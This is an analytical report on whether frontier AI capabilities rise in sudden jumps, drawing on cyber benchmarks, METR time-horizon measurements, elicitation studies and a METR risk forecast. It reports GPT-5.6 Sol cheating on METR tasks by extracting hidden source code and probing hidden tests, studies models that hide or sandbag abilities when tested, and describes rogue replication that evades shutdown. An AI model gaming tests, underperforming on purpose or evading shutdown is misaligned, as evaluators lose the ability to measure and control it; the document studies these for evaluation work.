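Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), it estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Neither interval includes zero, so both models scored above the trend on this index.

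Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which became available only after the first comparisons with GPT-5.5. Scores on several older benchmarks were already near the maximum, so the two models looked similar on them. A developer relying on the older benchmarks might have missed the break.

The index mostly measures exploit development, turning a known software flaw into a working attack. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes Mythos Preview's ability at this task as "a step-change over previous frontier models". The paper appeared on Anthropic's own site, but Epoch AI's index supports its claim.

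The evidence of a jump is less clear for finding flaws than for exploiting them. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws with Mythos Preview, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones on a similar budget. In curl, a heavily audited software library whose maintainers had already checked the code with several AI tools, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. It may therefore have improved suddenly at exploiting flaws but more gradually at finding them.

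*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic didn't train the model on security-related tasks, and that its hacking skills arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. If so, this kind of jump is harder to anticipate than one a developer intends, and leaving hacking out of the training isn't enough to prevent dangerous hacking skill. Someone who is good at finding out why a program fails has much of the skill needed to make it fail on purpose, so a sharp rise in coding ability is a reason to repeat the hacking tests. Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's account because they don't have access to the training data.

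### Longer software tasks

METR measures AI agents' time horizons on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each agent attempts over a hundred tasks, six times each, and METR fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the time a human expert needs for a task. The 50% horizon is the human completion time at which the curve crosses 50%.

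On the larger set of tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January, this horizon was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023. It was an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), about three and a half hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and over five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). The horizon doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, every three months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5, and every six months between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

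The unevenness may not be real, because changing the tasks can shift the results by a similar amount. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes on the original tasks, and the new figure differs from that by nearly three months of progress at the recent pace. METR found that its new estimates generally fell within the uncertainty of the old ones, so the uncertainty is wide enough to hide a moderate jump. In March it also corrected a calculation error that had affected its measurements.

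Mythos Preview barely changes METR's trend. AISI calculated from METR's data that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4.0 months with Mythos Preview included. In AISI's own tests, by contrast, the model was far above the trend, so the jump may have been specific to hacking. But METR tested an early version of the model, and it warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It also had no results for GPT-5.5 as of May 2026. METR's series therefore can't rule out a jump in general software ability that spring.

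Models may also improve abruptly at individual tasks even when the horizon rises smoothly. METR found that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If later models are similar, many tasks may go from constant failure to constant success within a generation or two while the average rises smoothly. The average could then give little warning to a developer worried about one particular task.

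METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work because they are self-contained and a computer can score the results. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge their work as a whole, so the time horizons it measures may rise at a different pace from agents' ability to carry out a real attack.

### Biology, self-replication and persuasion

In biology, models' scores on knowledge tests kept rising after the early gains on AISI's microbiology questions. By December 2025, AISI had found models that outperformed researchers with PhDs on tests of scientific knowledge, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology. Once scores pass expert level, evaluators learn little from further gains about how much practical help a novice would get.

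AISI also reported that models were helping untrained people succeed at laboratory work they couldn't have done before. A randomised trial with 153 novices, published in 2026, tested models from mid-2025, so its results came with the kind of delay Anthropic had described. A single trial also can't show how fast the help is increasing. To measure that, researchers would have to repeat the same laboratory tasks with several generations of models and similar groups of novices.

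The public evidence on self-replication is thinner. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that AISI found early signs of abilities linked to autonomy, but only in tightly controlled experiments, and found no harmful or spontaneous behaviour. Testers also need to score the separate steps here, because a model that can rent a server and copy files but fails to pay for the server scores zero for complete self-replication, even though it may lack only one skill.

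Persuasion is harder to track over time because the results depend on the people tested as well as the model. Suppose one experiment measures how much a chatbot changes people's opinions about a tax, and another measures how much money a newer chatbot persuades them to give to charity. If the newer model has a larger effect, it may be more persuasive, or people may be easier to persuade about charity than about taxes. Researchers can tell which only if they test both models on the same subject with similar participants.

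### Step sizes on a general index

Results for many models across many subjects can show how often general ability rises in large steps. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks on one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. The best score among non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year.

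The largest increases in the record score came when reasoning models arrived. In September 2024, o1-mini beat the previous record by 6.6 points, with o1-preview slightly behind it, and in December o1 added another 6.0. Eleven more models set records by June 2026, each by 3.2 points or less. Of these thirteen increases, only the first two were clearly larger than the uncertainty in the scores. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 167, about 4.5 points above the June record.

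This suggests that a new training method can produce a larger step than a bigger model does. Other comparisons in Epoch AI's data support this:

- Alibaba released two versions of a model with 235 billion parameters in July 2025. The version trained to reason scored 5.7 points higher than the other, although they were the same size.
- OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model, came out two months after o1 and scored 5 points lower.
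- Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, and that OpenAI used less than a seventh of that for GPT-5. GPT-5 came out a month later and scored about 3 points higher. Epoch AI labels both estimates speculative.

Reasoning did not always bring a large gain. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored only about one point more than the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash, released a month earlier, though the uncertainty in both scores is wide. In another analysis, Epoch AI says the acceleration only roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. It dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models.

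If new methods cause the largest steps, developers can't forecast those steps by extrapolating from training computation. Caputo's objection to laws based on training computation therefore also applies to forecasts. But a developer usually knows when it is using a new method and can test more carefully then, though outsiders may not find out until the model is released.

Testing less often also makes steps look larger. If the best score rose smoothly by 14 points a year, a regulator that compared the best models every six months would see steps of 7 points, larger than any step between record-holders. A single company's scores can also rise less evenly than the overall record. Claude Fable 5 scored 4.8 points more than Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released less than two weeks before, but it raised the overall record by only 0.8 points.

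The index also can't settle the argument about Mythos Preview, because that model isn't among the record-holders in Epoch AI's table.

### Benchmarks that rose within months

Scores on a single benchmark can rise much faster than Epoch AI's general index. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, solved fewer than 10% of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematical problems. GPT-5.5, released the following April, solved about 75%, and Claude Fable 5 solved 88% in June, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.5 scored less than 9 points above Opus 4.5, a gain that usually takes about seven and a half months.

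Scores rose similarly fast on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reported a best score of 0.5% in March 2026 and 62.7% in early September, when it tested GPT-6 Astra with its standard software. Claude Opus 5 had scored about 30% in July, so the rise took at least two large steps.

Smooth progress can produce a steep rise in a benchmark score if the benchmark's problems are similarly difficult. Suppose every problem requires an ability between 150 and 160 points on Epoch AI's index. Models that gain 14 points a year will cross this range in less than nine months. Their score will go from 0% to 100% in that time, even though their general ability has risen at a constant pace.

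A particular dangerous ability may resemble a single benchmark more than an average of many. Breaking into a hospital's network requires certain skills at a certain level, and a steadily improving model may pass that level quickly. What an attacker can do can therefore change suddenly even if the general index rises smoothly. Testers can use the index to predict such a change only if they know roughly what score the ability requires, and they usually learn that when a model first shows the ability.

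### What the published scores leave open

Published tests mostly compare finished models, so they can't show how an ability developed between two releases. Developers save copies of a model during training. Suppose OpenAI had tested three successive copies of GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy, with 12 attempts each, and they had succeeded 2, 7 and 12 times. The ability would have risen gradually during training, but outsiders would have seen a jump from GPT-5.6 Sol's complete failure to GPT-6 Astra's complete success. If the copies had succeeded 0, 0 and 12 times, the ability would have appeared suddenly during training, and even a developer that tested along the way would have had little warning.

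Part of an apparent jump may also come from testers giving the new model better tools or more time than the old one.

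## Do surprises after testing come from scale or from incomplete elicitation?

Testers can find out how much of a jump came from better tools by giving the old model the same tools. If the old model then shows the new ability, it already had the ability and the first test failed to elicit it. If it still fails, the new model's success comes from its training, and the cause could be a larger training run, better data or a new training method.

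The invented company's first model took over three practice networks, or seven when testers let it retry its failed attempts. Its second model took over fifteen. Suppose the testers had let the second model retry too, and that it would have taken over nine networks otherwise:

| | Without retries | With retries |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 3 | 7 |
| Second model | 9 | 15 |

With retries for both, the second model scores about twice as high as the first. Comparing its 15 with the first model's original score of 3 would make it look five times as good. If the testers first add retries to the old model, four of the twelve extra networks come from the retries and eight from training. If they first compare the models without retries, training adds six and the retries add the other six. Both calculations are correct. Retries help the second model more than the first, so part of the gain depends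 on both causes.

In any capability test, a failure is weaker evidence than a success, so testers who attribute a jump to training may later have to change their minds. They also have to avoid supplying the ability themselves. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, say that a model exhibits a capability if it does a task well on typical inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A reasonable prompt could tell the model to act as a professional translator, but it couldn't include a French–English dictionary, which would provide much of the ability being tested. Testers should be equally careful with a tool that carries out most of a cyberattack by itself, and with a long round of fine-tuning that could teach the model something new.

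### Step-by-step prompting after GPT-3

OpenAI's researchers reported in 2020 that GPT-3 did better on some tasks when the prompt included a few solved examples. In 2021, other researchers had models write down intermediate results before answering, which helped with arithmetic. In 2022, Jason Wei and others gave a model examples that showed the reasoning as well as the answer, and the model then worked through new problems step by step.

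This technique doesn't change the model, so people could use it on GPT-3 two years after OpenAI trained it. If GPT-3 can solve a problem only with step-by-step prompting, it already had that ability in 2020, and by the retest criterion the surprise came from incomplete elicitation. OpenAI's testers could hardly have prevented the surprise, because the technique did not exist yet.

Google trained PaLM in several sizes on the same amount of text, which lets researchers compare the effect of prompting with the effect of model size. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made this comparison on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Step-by-step prompting improved the 62-billion-parameter model more than a ninefold increase in size did.

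Larger models usually benefit more from step-by-step prompting, and small models gain little even from ordinary solved examples. A tester might therefore find that a small old model fails with or without step-by-step prompting, while a large new one succeeds only with it. The ability would then require both the larger model and the better prompt, so a developer can't dismiss a technique because it did nothing for the last model.

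### Measuring improvements in training computation

A ten-point rise on a mathematics test is hard to compare with a ten-point rise on a reading test. Davidson and colleagues put improvements made after training on one scale by calculating a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training computation would have to increase to reach the same score without the improvement. If an improved model performs as well as an unimproved one trained with five times as much computation, the gain is 5.

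In one example, a second model, called a verifier, picked the best of many proposed solutions to math problems. It picked correct solutions about 8 percentage points more often when people had checked every step of the solutions it learned from, not just the final answers. Using about 200 times as much training computation raised the score by 20 points. If each doubling of computation adds the same number of points, an 8-point rise equals the gain from using 200^(8/20), or about 8, times as much computation.

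Most of the post-training enhancements in the survey had a gain above 5, and some were above 20:

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training computation | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tasks, less on others | None | 5 to 50 times as much |
| Step-by-step prompting | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times as much |
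| Access to a web browser | Over 13 on answering questions | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| A calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| A verifier that picks the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times as much |

The low one-time costs matter for safety because many people could afford to improve a model they already had. Few companies could afford to train one as large as GPT-4, whose training computation cost an estimated $50 million. This difference strengthens Caputo's objection to laws based on training computation.

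The individual figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and the researchers who invented a technique may have reported the tests on which it looked best. The gain can also be huge only because extra training computation barely helps on a test. For one model fine-tuned on scientific papers, the formula gave a gain of 1.2 million on hard mathematics, which suggests that the method doesn't work there. The estimates for step-by-step prompting are probably also too high, because Google had trained the largest PaLM on too little text for its size. A later set of models showed smaller gains.

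Many enhancements are also narrow. The model with a calculator and search engine had a translation tool too, but its translations did not improve significantly. Gains from combined techniques don't simply multiply either. If two techniques worth a factor of 10 each help with the same task, they are probably worth much less than a factor of 100 together.

Not all of these gains count as elicitation. Step-by-step prompting only brings out what a model can already do, but the fine-tuning on scientific papers probably taught the model a lot of new mathematics, since it used about a tenth as much computation as the original training. The model may not have had the ability before that fine-tuning, so a developer who tested it earlier wouldn't necessarily have missed anything.

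### Recovering deliberately locked abilities

Greenblatt and colleagues tested how well elicitation works by deliberately hiding abilities the models had, so they knew what elicitation should recover. They fine-tuned models with about 7 billion parameters to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Then they tried to recover the abilities through further fine-tuning, without using the password.

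A single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the locked ability on tasks with long answers, such as writing code, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. One demonstration is far too little to teach a model to program, so these results are good evidence that fine-tuning can reveal an ability the model already has. Demonstrations on one type of problem also unlocked the ability to solve other types, and even abilities locked with a different password.

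Recovery was less complete when the demonstrations were poor. The researchers could still recover most of the ability in many cases through reinforcement learning, as long as the initial demonstrations weren't too weak. But testers can reward good answers only if they can recognise them. If a model can do something that no human can demonstrate or judge, fine-tuning may not reveal it. The experiment therefore doesn't resolve Barnett and Thiergart's doubts about dangerous methods that no human has thought of.

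The locks were also artificial, and the models were small even by 2024 standards. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can undo one kind of concealment, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning will undo every kind.

Even when no one has locked their abilities, models can recognise that they are being tested and do worse than they could. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) mentions this as one reason a developer's test result is only a lower bound on a model's capability. METR (2026) observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its evaluation environment, though this alone doesn't show that the model deliberately underperformed.

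Underperformance is a failure of elicitation, but more time or better tools won't necessarily fix it. If the old model also underperforms in the retest, testers who use the retest criterion will wrongly conclude that it lacks the ability and that the new model gained it through training. Fine-tuning is a more promising check. As *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) explains, it changes the model, so it can expose abilities that no test of the unchanged model could.

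### Small differences between coding tools

OpenAI's post-training has at times improved a model much more than outside testers could. METR (2024) tested agents built on different versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to measure how much they improved after their main training. According to a summary by PulseAugur, a news aggregator, OpenAI's post-training raised the agents' performance by 26 percentage points, about as much as switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. METR's own changes to prompts and tools produced smaller gains that were not statistically significant.

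This suggests that outsiders may find it hard to make a well-tuned model far more capable. It is less reassuring about the developer's own improvements, because a policy that required new tests only after a new main training run could have missed one as large as a model generation.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), a more recent test of programming ability, also found small differences between tools. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, their developers' own coding products, and ran both models in its standard software. To judge whether the differences were due to chance, METR repeatedly drew random samples from its results. Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would produce, and GPT-5 did better with Codex in only 14.5%.

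*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* compared several harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work. Switching harnesses changed the share of tasks a model solved by at most 8 percentage points, but it changed the number of tokens (short pieces of text, often single words) used per solved task by a factor of up to 40. A harness that barely changes a test score can therefore make an attack much cheaper, so an attacker with a fixed budget can try far more often.

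A commenter on the LessWrong post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* suggests a possible explanation for the small differences. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models on tasks such as programming, which should bring out most of what the models can easily do there. The commenter guesses that the elicitation gap has shrunk or stayed the same since GPT-4, but could still be large on messy tasks whose results are hard to check. Real cyberattacks and biology projects are often messier than programming tests, so small gaps in programming are weak evidence about those dangers.

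### What a larger budget reveals

A test can also understate a model's ability by stopping it too early. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it measures their time horizons, but allows up to 100 million in its simulated networks. It chose the lower limit to compare models over time, and acknowledges that the lower limit understates what they can do. AISI expects that performance would improve further with a budget above 100 million tokens.

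The two limits apply to different tests, so comparing their results doesn't give the size of the gap. GPT-5.5 allows a more direct comparison. With the lower limit, it did not always succeed at one of AISI's six longest tasks, but it solved that task every time when AISI removed the limit. This is an elicitation gap, because the model and the task stayed the same.

A similar-looking result for Claude Mythos Preview has a different cause. An early version completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version with the same name did so in 6 of 10, and also completed a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before. Anthropic had given AISI a later copy from the model's development, so by the retest criterion this points to training. The difference on the first network is weak evidence by itself. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would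 still get at least six of the nine successes almost one time in five. But the case shows that testers need to record which copy of a model they tested, as well as its name.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, studied the effect of larger budgets more systematically. They gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic far more tokens than usual and let them submit repeated answers. The benefit depended heavily on the test:

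| Test | Usual limit, in tokens | Larger limit | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

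The FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve problems and varied widely between models. The usual limits for the software tests were already generous, so raising them could add little. By contrast, all ten models that AISI tested on 71 hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. A developer who stops such a test early could seriously underestimate what a well-funded attacker would achieve.

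Some of the gain depends on how the researchers counted successes. They gave a model credit if any of its submissions was correct, and allowed up to 999 per attempt. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points if the model was told whether each answer was right, and only 9.3 if it wasn't. Someone who asks a model a difficult factual question usually can't provide this feedback, but a hacker often can, because he sees whether he has got into the network. Giving credit for any correct submission may therefore be appropriate for cyberattacks even if it exaggerates the model's usefulness as an expert adviser.

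McFadyen and colleagues also applied the retest criterion on a large scale, giving models released between May 2025 and March 2026 the same tools and large budgets. They counted a task as within a model's reach if the model succeeded in at least two independent attempts. On all the tests they analysed this way, newer models could reach more tasks. For hacking, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, the improvement was greatest on the hardest tasks. Much of the progress from one model to the next must therefore come from training rather than larger budgets.

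But training also affects how much a model gains from a larger token budget. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving fairly early as they used more tokens, while the newer ones mostly kept improving. A low limit can therefore hide more of a new model's ability than of an old one's. If testers keep the limit fixed for years to make scores comparable, they may see only a small improvement between two models whose full abilities differ greatly.

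Raising the limit may not be enough, either. *Knowing is not enough; we must apply*, another LessWrong post, found that agents used a smaller share of their budget as it grew. It also describes changing the software to make the agents use more of it. Testers should therefore check how much of its budget a model used before they conclude that extra budget didn't help.

### One model with two scores on the same day

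A clear recent example of an elicitation gap comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, on the same day, GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

The Standard harness works the same way for all companies' models and carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises long conversations. The two best scores came from different levels of reasoning effort, but the gap remains when the level is the same. At the "high" setting, Astra scored 54.8% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

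Memory mattered more than additional reasoning in this case. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% using the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points higher than it scored using the Standard harness at maximum effort. The higher-scoring run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000, so testers can't assume that the most expensive run shows a model's best performance.

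OpenAI had already found a similar gap in the older GPT-5.6 Sol, whose official score was only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each move, so it had to work out the game again every time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI fixed both problems and tested the unchanged model again on the public puzzles:

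| | Reasoning discarded between moves | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public puzzles | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private puzzles | 62.7% | 99.9% |

With the first harness, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored just over a third of what it could. But GPT-6 Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol with either kind of harness, so most of the jump between them came from training. The comparison is approximate because the two models played different sets of puzzles. Also, OpenAI itself ran the retest of GPT-5.6 Sol, and it had a commercial interest in showing that the official score was too low.

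Many people instead compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, as TNW had done in its early coverage. That 92-point gap overstates the new model's advance because it combines the effect of training with the effect of the harness. With the Standard harness for both models, the gain is about 55 points.

The Standard harness is still useful for comparing companies' models under equal conditions, but a test for dangerous capabilities is meant to find out what people could do with the model. OpenAI preserves reasoning and summarises long conversations in its own products, so a test without these features would measure a weaker system than its users have.

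### When scoring changes the result

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol produced even larger differences, this time because the model often cheated on METR's software tasks. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model with the same harness. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

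METR's estimate of the model's 50% time horizon depends on how it counts these attempts. If METR counts them as failures, as it normally would, the estimate is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If it leaves them out, the estimate rises to 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data. If it counts them as successes, the estimate exceeds 270 hours.

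METR used the same model and the same attempts for all three estimates, so the dispute is about scoring. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest because the attempts were scored differently, not because METR discovered more ability. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest figure would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest would be nearly seven working weeks. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. It relied on the long-term trend and further test scores that OpenAI had shared to judge that the model was not far ahead of others.

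The right scoring method depends on which danger testers are assessing. Finding the answer in a hidden file doesn't show that a model can do weeks of honest software work, but exploiting the test this way is relevant evidence of whether it can break into systems. It would still be a mistake to report 270 hours of hacking ability, since the flaw in the test may have been easy to exploit.

Incomplete elicitation may also have lowered the disputed score of 11.3 hours. When a model cheats, testers don't find out whether it could have solved the task properly. METR thinks that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so testers could fix the flaws, state the rules more clearly and run the same model again. If it then solved the long tasks without cheating, the original score would have been too low because of poor elicitation as well as the choice of scoring.

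### Different remedies for the two causes

To reduce elicitation gaps, testers should give a model at least the tools, time and feedback that its users or attackers are likely to have, and fine-tune it where they can. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting how performance changes with the budget instead of giving a single score. Readers can then see whether the model's success rate was still rising at the largest budget, which would mean the test hadn't reached the model's limit.

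Developers should also disclose their methods. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capability is a claim about a testing configuration unless it describes how the testers elicited the result. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* recommends that developers publish scores as lower bounds, together with the test conditions, and that they elicit capabilities before release when they will have no control over the model afterwards, as with published weights.

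When someone invents a technique such as step-by-step prompting, developers need to retest the models they have already released as well as the next one. Until they do, the safety margin has to cover any capability the technique adds. The retest is most useful if the developer can still restrict the model. If the weights are public, the developer can only warn defenders.

If training caused the jump, better tests of the old model would not have revealed it. The developer needs to forecast what the next model will be able to do and take smaller steps between the models it trains and tests. Outsiders need to know what changed in training. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it considered the model a low-risk incremental improvement. The model's time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes was in line with the trend, and METR believed OpenAI had made no risk-critical changes to its architecture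 or training incentives. A major new training method would have made the trend a less reliable guide.

Developers will often need both remedies for the same model. In the invented example, retries added four networks to the first model's score and six to the second's. A company that measured the elicitation gap once and assumed it would stay at four would underestimate its new model, even if it perfectly forecast the score without retries. Developers therefore have to measure the gap again for each new model.

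## Does the warning come early enough, and is it acted on?

A developer that measures each new model carefully still has to forecast what the next one will be able to do, and then act on that forecast. In November 2025, METR published a forecast precise enough to check later. It had just evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and wanted to know whether the models OpenAI built over the next six months could pose either of two dangers. The first was making AI researchers more than ten times as fast. The second was "rogue replication", in which an AI system acquires the resources it needs to run without humans and evades attempts to shut it down.

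### METR's forecast for April 2026

METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% time horizon of 162 minutes, but could only place the true value between 75 and 350 minutes. It was also unsure how fast OpenAI's models had been improving. To account for both uncertainties, it drew many random samples from its test results and calculated a horizon and a growth rate from each.

METR then extended each result into the future, starting 60 days before the release because OpenAI might already have been using an equally good model internally by then. If so, its best unreleased model could be further ahead by the time of the release. For each future date, METR took as its worst case the value that only 2.5% of the projections exceeded, which was 13 hours and 25 minutes for April 2026. METR believed that most other ways of extending the trend would give an upper limit below 20 hours.

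A simpler calculation shows how cautious this was. METR had found that horizons doubled about every seven months over the long run and every four months more recently. Five months of growth from 2 hours and 42 minutes would give these results:

| Doubling time | Clock starts at release | Clock starts 60 days earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months | 4.4 hours | 5.4 hours |
| Four months | 6.4 hours | 9.0 hours |

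METR's worst case is higher because it also allows for a longer starting horizon and faster growth. It doesn't allow for a breakthrough in algorithms or an exceptionally large increase in computation. METR also relied on assurances from OpenAI without verifying them. For example, OpenAI said it had shared any technique known to improve the model's performance drastically.

### Scoring the forecast

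METR later measured three newer OpenAI models, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, twice the estimate for GPT-5.2, so the estimate for GPT-5.2 was about six hours. Smith gives about 5.7 hours for GPT-5.4, but the article is labelled as AI-generated, so the figure needs confirmation. That figure counts attempts to game the test as failures, and would be higher if they counted as successes.

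Both figures are well below the worst case, so the forecast held for the two OpenAI models with known horizons. It could not be checked for GPT-5.5, the model most likely to have proved it wrong, because METR had no horizon for that model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and it did much better than the trend on AISI's hacking tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, for which METR (2026) could not give a robust horizon, came out in June, too late to count.

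Anthropic's models did better. Opus 4.6 came close to the worst case in February, and Mythos Preview passed it that spring with a result of "at least 16 hours". This doesn't count as a miss, because METR's forecast covered only OpenAI, but it does show that the public can't use a forecast for one company to judge how soon any company will reach a given level.

METR had also changed its tasks in the meantime, which raised its estimate of GPT-5's horizon by more than half. Raising the forecast's worst case in the same proportion would put it at about 20 hours, and nobody could say whether Mythos Preview exceeded that.

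The original tasks could hardly have shown a model reaching 13 hours. METR calculated the horizon of a hypothetical agent that matched the best result of any real agent on every task, and got only about 10 hours. In January 2026, METR expanded the set from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Only five tasks in the larger set take a person 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours, and Lee quotes METR's David Rein as calling the measurement "extremely noisy".

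METR has since added much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that progress remained exponential on some tasks, but that models were weaker at work requiring judgment. When METR had models design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

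The 60-day allowance for unreleased models may now be too short. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) describes three Anthropic models that were still unreleased on 5 November 2026, one of which had finished training in July, at least 97 days earlier. With a four-month doubling time, allowing 97 days instead of 60 would raise the worst case by about a quarter. However, Anthropic's practice in 2026 is weak evidence of OpenAI's in 2025, and METR thought that confidential information it had received from OpenAI supported the 20-hour limit.

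### Why a longer horizon need not mean the danger has arrived

METR's conclusion that the risk was low didn't depend on the horizon staying below 13 hours, because METR argued that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for either danger. To work ten times as fast, researchers would need AI to do nearly all their engineering with very little supervision. If reviewing and correcting the AI's code takes 15% of the time they would have needed to write it, they can work at most about seven times as fast. METR had also seen agents complete hour-long programming tasks but make catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

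OpenAI's internal data support this conclusion. Its *Research acceleration* estimates that in March 2026 its agents completed 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 13% of those that would take four to eight. By October the rates were 46% and 35%. With success rates like those in March, a tenfold speed-up at OpenAI within METR's six months is very unlikely.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on METR's trend greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. The argument is a serious objection to reading a 12-hour horizon as 12 hours of a researcher's work. It matters less for METR's conclusion about risk, because METR had treated its test results as a rough upper limit on real-world ability. The comparison over time is also uncertain because staff may have changed which tasks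 they gave to agents as the models improved, a warning from OpenAI reported in the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

Anthropic staff who used the best internal model in autumn 2026 estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Taken literally, that would exceed METR's tenfold limit. But the estimate came from interviews and informal polls, and METR found that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. The estimate also came from a different company, months after the period METR's forecast covered.

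Neither the forecast nor the risk conclusion covered deliberate misuse. A hospital's security team could therefore have read METR's report, found every statement in it correct, and still been unprepared for the hacking ability of the models that arrived in April.

### Seven months from High to Critical

That November, in its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), OpenAI rated the model below its High threshold for hacking but expected later models to cross it "in the near future". A model reaches High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max completed most of OpenAI's simulated attacks but was not consistent enough to reach High. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended harder tests and faster investment in safeguards.

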